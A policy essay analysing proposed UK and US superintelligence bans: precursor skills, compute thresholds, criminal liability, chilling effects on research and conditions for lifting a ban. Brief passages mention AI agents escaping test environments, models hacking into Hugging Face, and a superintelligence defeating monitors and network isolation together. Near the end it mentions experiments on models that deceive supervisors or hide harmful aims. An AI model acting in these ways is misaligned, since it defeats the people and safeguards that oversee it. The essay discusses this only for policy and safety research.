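The Home Secretary would have to list compute as a precursor resource, meaning a measurable input that is essential to work towards superintelligence, but the draft does not cap compute. Government-designated suppliers would have to record who receives their compute, how much, and for what purpose as far as they know. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was using compute to commit an offence.

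Precursor skills are abilities whose growth suggests that superintelligence is getting closer. The draft names four: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, for example by filtering training data and not rewarding the relevant behaviour in training. Work designed to materially improve one of them would count as facilitating superintelligence, which would carry a sentence of up to life.

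An accelerant is a research goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The draft names one, automated AI research, and intentionally pursuing it would also carry up to life in prison. The offence covers AI that does a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy", meaning that the AI shapes the aims, designs or methods without a person having specified or approved them before each material stage.

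The draft also lets the government act before anyone breaks the law. If a system's precursor skills have reached or are approaching a level that threatens national security, the Home Secretary can issue a renewable order for the developer to stop for up to six months. Inspectors can require access to a system and test it without letting the company watch. Ministers would have to review the reasoning behind the required precautions at least every six months. That is frequent for the British government, but at the rate METR currently measures, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about three- or fourfold in six months.

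### Today's systems under an early trigger

Bans with early triggers face the opposite complaint. Schlangen argues in Reason that, by its sponsors' own account, the US bill would outlaw AI that leading companies have already built. In the press release introducing the bill, Sanders and Casar said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both are on the bill's list of banned traits. Schlangen accepts that people could argue over whether the doubling METR found counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers automation, without that qualifier.

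A press release is weak evidence of what a statute means, and "automate" is less clear than Schlangen suggests. If it means doing all of AI research, current models fall outside the ban, because METR found that people still do the most important parts. If automating any part is enough, the ban would cover software that has been used to search for better network designs since the 2010s. A court would presumably choose a meaning between these two, but developers could not be sure which one.

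This ambiguity doesn't solve the bill's problem, because a system needs only one of the traits to qualify. The OpenAI systems that broke into Hugging Face appear to have the hacking trait on any ordinary reading, however a court interpreted "automate". Schlangen's main point therefore holds for at least some current systems.

The sponsors may have meant to cover such systems. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, but he did not promise to exempt the leading general models. In their summary, Sanders and Casar say the new department would supervise the destruction of superintelligence but only the removal of dangerous capabilities such as unauthorised cyberattacks. This suggests that they expect companies to repair some models and keep them, which a flat prohibition on possession does not obviously allow. Congress could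 fix this by giving developers time to remove a banned trait before any penalty applies.

The British draft is more lenient toward existing systems. It penalizes work that improves a precursor skill but does not forbid a company to own or run a model that already has one. A British company could probably keep its current model on the market but would risk prosecution for improving the next one's hacking ability. Since hacking ability tends to improve along with general programming ability, that could still stop much ordinary progress. When someone's work has in fact improved a precursor skill, the draft presumes that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the person ignored the risk or took it unreasonably.

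The offence of automated research could apply to work already under way. If a British laboratory organised its research as Anthropic does, with AI leading a quarter of it, its managers would have to show that a person had approved the aims and methods before each material stage. Work done "under human supervision" might or might not meet that standard. Nominal human involvement does not count in deciding whether a system has a precursor skill, but the definition of automated research has no matching rule, so a manager who approved every stage without reading the plans might keep the company within the law.

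### Compute limits and a ban on self-improvement

A legislator who wants to act early without banning current products could use a compute threshold. The US bill has one, but only for its temporary pause. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would begin immediately and apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. After the pause ended, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell such systems.

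A compute threshold has a large advantage over any test of ability because a developer can work out the number of operations before training starts. Nobody has to wait for a dangerous model to exist, or argue about what "greatly" means. But the threshold measures computation rather than ability, and the bill sets it low. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the pause would cover the successors to every leading model now on sale. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold as the bill, but imposes extra duties instead of a halt.

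Congress could raise the threshold above today's models, but it would soon need to lower it as training became more efficient. If the operations needed to reach a given level of ability halve every eight months, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about an eighth of that in two years. A fixed limit that was safe when Congress passed it would then allow an equally capable system.

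METR's findings point to the same weakness. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so an official who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an extreme case in which AI takes over AI research and improves its own software. It argues that such progress could be especially fast because it would not have to wait for factories to make more chips. This is the case that most worries supporters of a ban, and a compute threshold would be least useful there.

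Casar's proposed "skinny bill" would address that case directly by banning recursive self-improvement. In the interview that Reason cites, he said it would apply "until we have better control on the situation", which would make it a conditional ban, unlike his September bill. The narrower proposal has several advantages. It targets the process that could sharply shorten the doubling time, and it would not affect chatbots, medical tools or other products that play no part in building their successors. Developers could keep improving their models through human research, and regulators would have more time to notice what developers had built.

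It is hard to decide how much AI contribution to AI development a ban should allow. Schlangen notes that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the September bill, which never defines it. AI writes most of the leading companies' code, so each new model is already partly the work of earlier ones, and a ban on any AI contribution would stop frontier development as it now works. A ban that applied only once AI could do all the research would bring back the timing problem. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) similarly criticized the company's reasoning for overlooking the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

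A workable law would need a point in between, and the available measures are poor. The law could limit how much AI accelerates research, but METR spent eleven weeks inside a cooperative company and still could not rule out either 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Limiting the share of research that AI leads would mean relying on figures like Anthropic's 26%, which come from the company's own models. The British test of human approval is easier to inspect because approvals leave records. If the law required the person approving each stage to understand it, research could go no faster than people could follow, which would slow the feedback even if nobody could measure the speed-up.

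These proposals all face the same trade-off. A trigger at superintelligence itself leaves today's products alone but may come too late, while one early enough to help will catch some systems that people already use, because the abilities that could lead to superintelligence have begun to appear in them. How serious that is depends on what the trigger sets off. A law could require registration above a compute threshold, inspection when a model shows a precursor skill, and a halt when AI begins to direct its own improvement, with prison only for those who defy the halt. The British draft includes some steps of this kind, in its registers, inspections and emergency orders, but it makes automated research punishable by life imprisonment from the day the law takes effect. Schlangen's criticism is hardest to answer for the US bill, which attaches criminal penalties to possessing a system with any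 one of six traits.

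## Whether a ban would deter useful AI work

Criminal penalties can also stop work that the law permits. If a laboratory's lawyers can't tell whether a project is legal, they may advise dropping it, and outsiders will never learn what it would have produced. ITIF warned that a ban would sacrifice medical and scientific advances, and deterring lawful projects would add to those losses.

### The price of a small doubt

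Suppose a project is worth *V* to a company, the fine for breaking the law is *F*, and the company puts its chance of being found in breach at *p*. A company that cares only about money will drop the project when the expected fine, *pF*, is greater than *V*.

ControlAI's draft of the UK bill sets the maximum fine for a company at 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or £18 million if that is more. A company with a turnover of £10 billion therefore risks a fine of up to £1 billion. At that maximum, the expected fine would exceed the value of a £50 million medical project once the company put the chance of breach above 5%, so it could cancel the project even if its managers thought the work was very probably lawful.

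The fine depends on the size of the company, not the project, so small projects inside very large companies are the easiest to deter. A company with a turnover of £1 billion would keep the same £50 million project until the chance of breach reached 50%. A company with a turnover of £300 billion, roughly the size of Google's parent Alphabet, would drop it once the chance reached one in 600. Alphabet owns the laboratory that developed AlphaFold. A group could try to limit the fine by putting such work in a subsidiary with little turnover, but the draft also covers anyone who directs or controls the work, so the parent might be prosecuted too. A start-up with a turnover of £2 million could be fined nine times that amount.

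For most medical projects, *p* is probably tiny. Prosecutors would have to prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and a judge could impose far less than the maximum. But besides any fine, a court that convicts a company of developing superintelligence must order it to forfeit the relevant models, data and hardware, and must normally order their destruction. The judge can also add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the offence continues, or about £1.4 million a day for the £10 billion company. The managers also risk prison, and no employer can fully compensate them for that.

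The US bill proposed by Sanders and Casar includes a "corporate death penalty", meaning dissolution. They compare its 20-year maximum sentence for individuals to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If dissolution wiped out the shareholders of a company worth $500 billion, a one in 10,000 chance of breach would mean an expected loss of $50 million, enough to cancel out the value of a $50 million project. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune, the 20-year maximum applies only "in some cases", so lesser violations may carry lighter sentences.

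### When doubt makes companies careless

*Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), by Richard Craswell and John Calfee, shows that uncertainty about the law can make people either too cautious or not cautious enough. In their model, taking more care than the law requires lowers the chance of being punished by mistake, which encourages too much caution. But people who break the law may escape punishment, which encourages too little. Slight uncertainty around the right standard tends to produce too much caution, while wide uncertainty can produce too little.

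Suppose a company can build a narrow, broad or general version of a biology model. Legislators mean to allow the narrow and broad versions and forbid the general one, with a fine of £1 billion for breaking the ban.

| Version | Value | Chance of fine, slight doubt | Expected return | Chance of fine, haphazard enforcement | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | £40m | 0% | £40m | 0.6% | £34m |
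| Broad | £70m | 4% | £30m | 0.8% | £62m |
| General | £90m | 60% | −£510m | 1% | £80m |

If the law were clear and always enforced, the company would build the broad version. If the company were slightly unsure what the law allowed, it would build the narrow version instead, and the public would lose a lawful and more useful product. If enforcement were haphazard, the company would build the broad version, because choosing a narrower one would hardly reduce its risk.

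The US bill could have both effects. A university group with a specialised model can easily move further from what the bill forbids, so it may well give up useful features to be safe. A leading AI company would find this harder, because any one of six precursor traits makes a system illegal. If the company removes a model's hacking ability, the model may still be able to accelerate AI research. The company's realistic choices are to stop, move the work abroad, or carry on and hope that nobody prosecutes.

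### Recklessness, defences and personal liability

The details of the UK offences matter a great deal for *p*, and the best source for them is ControlAI's draft bill. The bill that Sobel presented appears to follow it closely. Pinsent Masons quotes the presented bill's definition of superintelligence, which matches the draft's except that "capabilities" has become "capability". The prohibition on development, deployment and operation quoted in The Next Web's *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (2026) also matches. Pinsent Masons mentions large fines and imprisonment but doesn't give the maximums, so the figures and defences discussed here come from the draft and could differ in Sobel's bill.

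The draft punishes reckless as well as intentional development of superintelligence. A person is reckless if their work carried a substantial risk of developing superintelligence, or of helping others to, and they either failed to consider that risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. This is a low threshold for a crime that carries a life sentence. A scientist who never thought about the risk could be guilty, whereas English courts have generally required proof that a reckless defendant was aware of the risk, at least since the House of Lords decided *R v G* in 2003.

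The US bill also covers recklessness, as Schlangen points out in Reason. American criminal law usually defines recklessness as consciously ignoring a substantial risk, so a scientist who was unaware of the risk would be protected. Staff at a leading AI company would have less protection, because they would find it hard to claim they had never heard the warnings.

Under the British draft, defendants also cannot defend themselves against the intentional offence by showing that they intended to produce "benefits of any kind", that they followed a voluntary code of practice, or that the work was an adjunct to research for other purposes. ControlAI had a clear reason for wanting this rule. Companies that aim to build superintelligence say that it will cure diseases, so a defence based on good intentions would excuse the people the ban is meant to stop. But because the offence extends to work on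 precursor skills, the rule also applies to people with much more modest aims. A firm that trains a model to break into hospital networks so that it can help hospitals secure them could not use that purpose as a defence. The rule does not apply to recklessness, where a court could presumably consider the value of the work in deciding what a reasonable person would have done.

Employees could also be personally liable. Anyone who is partly responsible for a company's offence, or who takes part in the work behind it, counts as having committed it. To use the due-diligence defence, an individual must show that they lacked intent, could not reasonably have known what they were contributing to, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An accountant could probably show all three, but an engineer who had raised doubts about a project would struggle with the second, because the doubts suggest knowledge.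 Under the draft, judges are to consider a person's seniority and efforts to reduce the risk, but only when deciding the sentence.

Other clauses reduce the chill. Before the Home Secretary can prescribe precautions for developers, ministers must explain to Parliament why the precautions go no further than the threat requires. The burden on each developer must also be proportionate to the risk that its work will improve a precursor skill. A hospital's image-reading software should therefore need very little paperwork. A developer who fails to take a precaution can plead a reasonable excuse, and the penalty for that failure is meant to be a fine. (The draft attaches the fine to the wrong subsection, one about ministers' duty to review the rules, which Parliament would have to correct.)

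These limits apply to the precautions, not to the main offence. A developer who ignores the precautions is presumed reckless if the lapse is connected to the risk, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Following all of them does not guarantee immunity. Courts must consider any extra precautions, except those designed to manage a superintelligence once it exists.

The draft also requires ministers to set up a scheme that lets people report accidental breaches without being prosecuted, provided they had taken prescribed measures to prevent them. This should encourage a laboratory to report a model that has unexpectedly learned to hack, instead of hiding it. But ministers would have six months from the bill's passage to create the scheme, while the offences would take effect after three, so for up to three months a laboratory that reported an accident could be giving prosecutors evidence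 against itself.

### The work most exposed

General-purpose scientific models are probably the most exposed to a ban, because their useful and dangerous abilities are hard to separate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that frontier AI, unlike conventional tools, can serve many purposes. A model that can read the literature, write analysis code and plan experiments for a cancer laboratory could also help someone make a pathogen. The British draft's precursor skills require independent action, so a model that waits for a scientist's instructions is less likely to be covered than one that runs a research programme by itself, though the second kind may be more valuable.

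A ban could affect AI for mathematics and software less directly. Neither mathematics nor programming is a precursor skill, but the draft would require developers to identify and manage abilities that are likely to carry over to one. Training a model to find errors in long proofs or large programs may well make it better at finding security holes. Developers could not easily prevent this by filtering the training data, since the data would have nothing to do with hacking.

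The draft also covers some less obvious work. One precursor skill is the ability to obtain money or run a business that earns enough to buy services or hire people. An AI agent that manages an online shop could fit that description. Another precursor skill is the independent design of technologies that seriously endanger the public, and the draft's examples include vehicles and robots that can cause physical harm. A model that designs safer cars might count, depending on how a court read "substantial risk". The offence of automated AI research also includes AI that designs chips meant mainly for AI, if it works with enough autonomy.

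A ban could hinder some safety testing. Measuring whether a model can hack does not improve its ability to do so, and government inspectors would have express powers to run such tests. But researchers sometimes train a copy of a model to be as dangerous as possible, to find out what a thief could do with it. This training is designed to improve a precursor skill, and its protective purpose would be no defence. The ban binds the Crown, so the UK AI Security Institute would have no automatic exemption. According to Schlangen, the US bill also forbids people to possess a system with a banned trait, so an outside laboratory could break the law just by holding a dangerous model to study it.

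Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run and modify it, could face prosecution over what other people do with it. The British draft's presumption of substantial risk extends to work "materially connected with" an improvement in a precursor skill. If a user retrained a published model to hack, prosecutors could argue that the publisher's work was connected to the result. They would still have to prove that publishing was unreasonable, but the publisher could not recall the model. The US bill covers easily modified systems, which also makes publishing weights riskier than selling access through a website.

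A ban would be much less likely to deter work on narrow tools. A program that predicts the shape of a protein cannot persuade people, earn money, hack computers or do AI research, and a person decides which protein to give it. It would also fall outside the US bill's performance test, especially if, as Stan describes the text, the test covers systems that beat people in most domains or tasks. The versions of AlphaFold took hundreds of times less computation to train than the threshold for the American pause. A developer might still pay a law firm for an opinion on such a tool, but the firm would have difficulty identifying a serious legal risk.

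### What happened to pathogen and stem cell research

Nobody can measure the effect of a superintelligence ban that no country has adopted, but economists and policy researchers have studied restrictions on biology.

After someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress tightened the rules on "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories had to register, their staff had to pass security checks, and unlawful possession became a crime. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez et al., PNAS, 2010) compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover, as a control.

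After 2002, the number of papers and authors grew, more new researchers entered the field, and American institutions collaborated more with each other. But authors also left at a higher rate, which did not happen in the control field. Research became roughly two to five times as expensive, measured by papers per million dollars of American research grants.

The rules probably do not account for all of that increase. The government put a lot of money into biodefence after the attacks, and a field whose funding rises suddenly tends to get less from each extra dollar. New laboratories also cost a great deal before they produce a paper. Because of this funding, the growth in papers is a poor test of whether the rules deterred research, which might have grown faster under lighter rules. The study does show that a field can expand under criminal penalties when the government wants the work done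 and pays for it.

American limits on stem cell funding had a clearer negative effect at first. In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines. Scientists could still use newer lines with private or state money. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern tracked papers that built on important earlier work, and compared changes in American output with those elsewhere and in similar areas of biology. American research on these cells fell 35 to 40% below the level they would have expected without the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. The later recovery came mainly from elite American universities and from Americans who worked with foreign partners.

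Neither case supports a numerical forecast for AI. Pathogen researchers could check whether an organism was on the list, but an AI developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. This suggests that either bill would discourage useful work more than the select-agent rules did. The stem cell policy withdrew funding but did not threaten researchers with prison for using other money, so its effect came partly from lost funding and only partly from caution. Private investors pay for most leading AI work, and they would react differently from a university that had lost a grant.

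The pattern of the stem cell recovery is more likely to carry over to AI. Institutions with money, lawyers and foreign partners found ways to continue, while others were slower to return. The largest AI companies could likewise pay for compliance more easily than a university department or a start-up, although the turnover-based fine would make them more nervous about each small project. A two-year dip would also do more harm in AI, where several generations of models are now released in that time.

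Regulation could also encourage useful work. The Commons committee argues that Britain will not get the full benefits of AI unless people trust it, and that AI agents breaking out of test environments have damaged that trust. If a hospital avoids AI because it fears an accident, credible rules might persuade it to start buying AI. That benefit would have to be weighed against the projects that developers abandoned. The committee does not endorse a ban as the way to achieve it.

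### Exemptions that a developer could rely on

Supporters of the bills reply that they want to keep useful AI. Sobel told the Commons that AI promised "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity", but that superintelligence would not be a tool at all. Roll Call reports a similar assurance from Casar about the US bill. There is no reason to doubt these assurances, but a company's lawyers will base their advice on the text of the law, because a sponsor's intentions would offer little protection against a prosecution ten years later.

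A safe harbour, meaning a rule that anyone who meets stated conditions has not committed the offence, would help more. The British draft comes close. It allows ministers to set test methods and thresholds for deciding whether a precursor skill has materially improved, but the results count as evidence without being conclusive. Parliament could make a passing result conclusive for developers who ran the tests honestly, and could add that following all the prescribed precautions rules out recklessness. It could also exempt good-faith safety testing in a secure facility if the tester registers the work and destroys any model made more dangerous for the test.

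A compute threshold could protect smaller projects. The threshold in the US bill applies only to the pause, while the ban on precursor traits appears to have no minimum size. Congress could apply that ban only above a set amount of computation, and a university could check whether its project was below the limit before it started training. The ban would then not cover a small model with strong hacking skills, so legislators might prefer to keep a separate rule for systems built to attack computers.

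Advance rulings would suit projects too unusual for a general exemption. Tax authorities already give binding answers to companies that describe a transaction before carrying it out. An AI regulator could do the same for a laboratory that submitted its training plan. If the ruling cut the chance of breach from 6% to 0.1%, the expected fine for the £10 billion company would fall from £60 million to £1 million, so it would keep its £50 million medical project. The ruling would have to lapse if tests later found a precursor skill, because neither side could be sure what the model would learn.

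The US bill begins to create such a system by requiring companies to submit plans before development and get approval before release. Congress would need to specify that approval protects a developer from prosecution and set a deadline for approval decisions. According to Stan, the pause would end only when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so hiring problems could delay a useful project above the threshold for years.

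Exempting protein predictors and other narrow tools would barely weaken a ban, because those tools are not a plausible route to superintelligence. General scientific models would be much harder to exempt. They do some of the most valuable work, but an exemption wide enough to let companies keep improving them freely would also cover much of the research that the ban is supposed to stop.

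## Whether the conditions for lifting a ban could ever be met

A ban would do less harm to useful work if it ended once the danger had passed. The 2025 statement would end the ban once scientists agreed on safety and the public consented, but Ball thinks the ban would keep scientists from reaching that agreement. In a debate with Tegmark, transcribed by The Cognitive Revolution, he said that nobody can settle the safety question by speculating, and that researchers have to "build the thing to some extent" and test it in a constrained setting.

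If Ball is right, a conditional ban would be permanent in practice. Scientists will not agree that superintelligence is safe without evidence from a superintelligent system, or something close to one, and the ban forbids anyone to build it. Ball adds that no number of tests can prove a system will never escape control. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, asked whether any technology from fire to cellphones had ever met both conditions, and suspected the proposal was an excuse to suppress AI "more or less forever".

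### Building part of it

Ball said researchers would need to build "at least big parts" of a superintelligence. A ban that used the statement's definition would still let a laboratory build a system that was superhuman only at programming or persuasion, isolate it and study how it behaved.

The US bill would leave much less room for research, because the ban on possession that Reason describes would also cover models kept for study. An early trigger reduces the risk that a ban starts too late, but it also blocks research that could produce evidence for lifting the ban. The sponsors' position is consistent, since their ban has no lifting condition. A legislator who wanted both an early trigger and a way to lift the ban would have to license some research on precursors to superintelligence.

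Ball's point about testing is also an argument against building superintelligence. If the safety of a superintelligence can be tested only after it is built, the first company to build one runs the experiment on everybody. Drug companies limit this problem by giving a new medicine to a few volunteers first, but a superintelligence that escaped from its test environment would affect people who had not volunteered.

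### Proof and acceptable risk

Ball's own account of aviation, which he offered as a criticism of Tegmark, weakens his claim about proving a negative. He noted that regulators approve aircraft without proof that they will never crash. Regulators certify the parts and look at the companies that make them, including how information flows through a supplier's business and who its risk officer is.

Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and wants developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The statement does not demand proof either. It requires broad agreement among scientists, who agree about many things they cannot prove.

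Aviation regulators examine parts because testing alone would take too long to show that an aircraft is safe enough. American guidance for large passenger aircraft says that a catastrophic system failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. A manufacturer would therefore need about three billion hours of testing without a catastrophic failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is low enough, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

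Engineers measure how often parts fail and combine the results. If two controls each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation is wrong if one event can disable both controls, so engineers look hard for such events.

A superintelligence could deliberately search for tricks that defeat several safeguards at once. Suppose a monitoring program and an isolated network would each fail to stop one escape attempt in 1,000. If they fail independently, one attempt in a million gets past both, but if the same tricks defeat both, one in 1,000 does. A clever system would also choose the tricks most likely to work. Nobody knows how to calculate a reliable failure rate for safeguards against an opponent cleverer than their designers.

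Ball is therefore right that aviation's methods do not yet transfer to superintelligence. But he told Tegmark that if someone could specify a stress test or evaluation with an acceptable threshold, he would be willing to make it a requirement. He expected companies to run it without a law if enough credible people supported it. He also said he would not have reacted so strongly to a statement about what guarantees laboratories should be able to give about their models. He thinks the actual statement's safety condition is too empty to guide research, but he does not rule out a condition that developers could meet.

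### Bans that ended, and one that did not

Few technologies had scientific consensus and public approval in advance, as the reader who asked about fire and cellphones pointed out. But hardly anyone demanded them, so the record does not show that the conditions are impossible to meet. Cases where scientists or governments halted work until they had better safeguards are more informative.

In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed that most of the work could resume under graded precautions, which included using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments there and asked a panel of residents to examine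 them. The council let the work go ahead in 1977, so most of the scientists and one sceptical city had accepted the research within about three years of the call for a pause.

In 2014 the American government paused funding for experiments that could make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017, after creating a new review process. Tegmark told Ball that the government has since restricted such research again, so a restriction that has been lifted can be reimposed.

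Commercial whaling is a better example for critics. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 seasons, and promised to reconsider by 1990, based on the best scientific advice. Its scientists developed a method for setting safe limits, which the commission accepted in 1994, but the ban is still in force. Many member governments oppose whaling regardless of the state of whale stocks, and changing the limits takes a three-quarters majority. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

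The statement's demand for public support could have a similar effect. Mowshowitz cites a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. (Tegmark told Ball that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, which seems to count everyone outside that 5%, including people with no opinion.) Opinion would have to change a great deal to meet the statement's condition of "strong public buy-in".

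If most people kept opposing superintelligence, a lasting ban would be the condition's intended result. The whaling ban shows a different danger, that a minority can stop a ban from being lifted even after the experts have done their part. The statement does not say who would measure agreement among scientists or support among voters, or how much would be enough. A law based on it would have to specify both, or opponents of lifting the ban could always ask for another survey.

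A conditional ban can also encourage companies to meet its conditions. Tegmark estimates that leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety. He says drug companies spend far more on safety and clinical trials, because they cannot sell a medicine without them. If AI companies needed a convincing safety argument before they could build superintelligence, they would have a commercial reason to pay for the missing science, unless they came to believe that no evidence would ever be enough.

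### Who would do the permitted research

Allowing some research to continue might answer Ball's first objection, but he sees a second danger in it. Under a ban, he said, only a "specially sanctioned group" could do that research. The group would then have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in existence, and might become "a global governmental cartel of some kind". Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism of the statement. Mowshowitz understood the two men to mean that people must either let someone build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible or accept a "global organization with essentially unchecked power". Mowshowitz said there must be other options.

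The monopoly Ball describes appears in existing proposals for an international AI project, which, according to the research group Forethought, usually place all frontier development under the project and prohibit it elsewhere. Forethought would give the project a monopoly only over capabilities that pose major risks, such as superintelligent agents with wide powers in the real world, and let others develop AI for cancer screening or forecasting.

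Other plans do not involve a central builder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes to halt dangerous advances everywhere while people keep access to today's safe applications. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. An agency that enforced such a halt would have great power over computing, but it would not own a superintelligence to use against everyone else.

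In the exchange on Mowshowitz's blog, a critic named Simeon made the related point that countries ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. Chemical weapons are an example. International inspectors check that member states comply with the treaty, and each state may keep up to a tonne of the most restricted chemicals for purposes such as medical research and protection, so the research exemption is spread across many governments. But a single controllable superintelligence might let its owner dominate the world, which a tonne of nerve agent does not. The comparison therefore supports a ban better than it supports letting a few laboratories work on the prohibited system.

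Governments could license several laboratories to avoid a monopoly, but each additional laboratory would increase the risk of a disastrous accident. If each had an independent 2% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one accident would be about 10% with five laboratories and 18% with ten. The laboratories could reduce the risk by sharing what they learned about safety, though rivals might be reluctant to do so.

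Alternatively, a government could keep one project and limit its power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to refuse key decisions, such as training a new model or giving a model wider permissions. The project would need a positive argument for safety before each new stage, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. These checks address the concern about unchecked power in an American project, but they would be harder to copy in a global body, which has no parliament above it. They also depend on the board getting accurate information from the people it supervises, and on the President and Congress not interfering when it refuses a decision.

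Without a ban, power could still end up in very few hands. Ball told Wiblin that if OpenAI reached a market value of $50 trillion, it would be "a really big problem for us". He hopes that open-source AI, which anyone can run and modify, might spread that power more widely, but he is not sure it would. A single company could win a race to superintelligence, and it would not need a treaty or an act of Congress to do so. The objection to concentrated power therefore applies with or without a ban. A ban at least lets legislators decide in advance who may develop superintelligence and who may halt that work.

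Ball could answer that a company can lose its lead, while a government monopoly tends to last. His wider fear, he told Wiblin, is that early regulation commits society to arrangements that are hard to undo. He told Tegmark that the Food and Drug Administration built its trials around average results in large populations, although cancer varies between patients, and that the people who run those trials now have an interest in keeping them. The people running a licensed superintelligence project would have a similar interest in keeping everyone else out. Ball would rather have regulators examine how AI companies manage their risks, as they do with banks, than approve each product. That would avoid the monopoly, but it would not stop a well-run company from building superintelligence.

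### Critics who want opposite repairs

Ball's preference for "never" over "until proven safe" makes more sense given the monopoly argument. If nobody may ever build superintelligence, nobody needs a licence to find out whether it is safe. Mowshowitz suspected that Ball would in fact have objected to "never" too. He may be right, since Ball's complaint that nobody can define superintelligence in a statute also applies to a permanent ban.

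Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, objects to the US bill for the opposite reason. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. He could accept a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting years, but he calls the bill "a permanent, unilateral ban" on research into superhuman AI, and thinks it is too broad and would leave the United States behind. He wrote on the day the bill was announced, before the full text was available. The sponsors also describe the ban as "permanent". "Unilateral" is fair in that the ban would not wait for other countries, although the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says the bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements.

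Marcus suggests that Sanders and Casar borrow wording from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. It would let work continue on narrow tools, and on systems significantly below the current frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. Developers could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had enough alignment, control and oversight. Alignment means that a system's aims match what its developers intend. Marcus likes this version because it gives companies a high standard to work towards and does not require an act of Congress to lift the restriction.

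| | Statement on Superintelligence | US bill | Aguirre's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would permit development | Agreement that it will be safe and controllable, plus public support | Repeal of the ban | Proof of sufficient alignment, control and oversight |
| Who decides | Scientists and the public | Congress | An independent authority |
| What the decision covers | Superintelligence in general | Superintelligence in general | The developer's proposed system |
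| Public support required | Yes | Only through elections | No |

Aguirre's wording addresses part of Ball's complaint because it specifies who decides. It also lets the authority judge one system at a time. If it approved a modest advance, researchers could study the result and use what they learned to judge the next proposal. A general ban that ends only when scientists agree about superintelligence as a whole has no intermediate steps.

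Marcus calls the approach "less overbearing", but at first it might stop more work than the 2025 statement would, because the next leading general-purpose model would probably need approval even if it were far from superintelligence. The standard is open to interpretation too. An authority that never found the evidence "sufficient" could also turn this wording into a permanent ban, without asking the public.

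In his essay Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues for keeping the "Gate" closed to the systems that worry him most, which combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Developers could still offer narrow programs, general systems at human level and passive "oracles", which answer questions but do not act. Researchers would have plenty to study, but no systems with all three traits.

How much it matters that a ban might never end depends on how likely disaster is without one. Ball put the chance that AI would take over and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%, though he later said he had made the figure up on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments did nothing. A permanent ban would sacrifice enormous benefits to avoid a tiny risk if Ball is roughly right, but few people would mind that it was permanent if Tegmark is. In *On restraining AI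 development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that critics who admit a realistic chance that humanity could survive only by holding AI back are in effect planning to die in that case. His argument doesn't apply to Ball, who thinks such a disaster very unlikely, but it is a serious problem for anyone who finds the danger credible and still rejects every form of restraint.

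### What researchers could learn without building it

Experiments on weaker models are the most direct source of evidence. Researchers can have a weak model supervise a stronger one, measure how often the stronger model deceives it, and repeat the test as the gap in capability grows. They can also train a model to hide a harmful aim and see whether another team finds it. These experiments can show that a safety method fails, and a method that cannot control today's models would be a poor choice for superintelligence.

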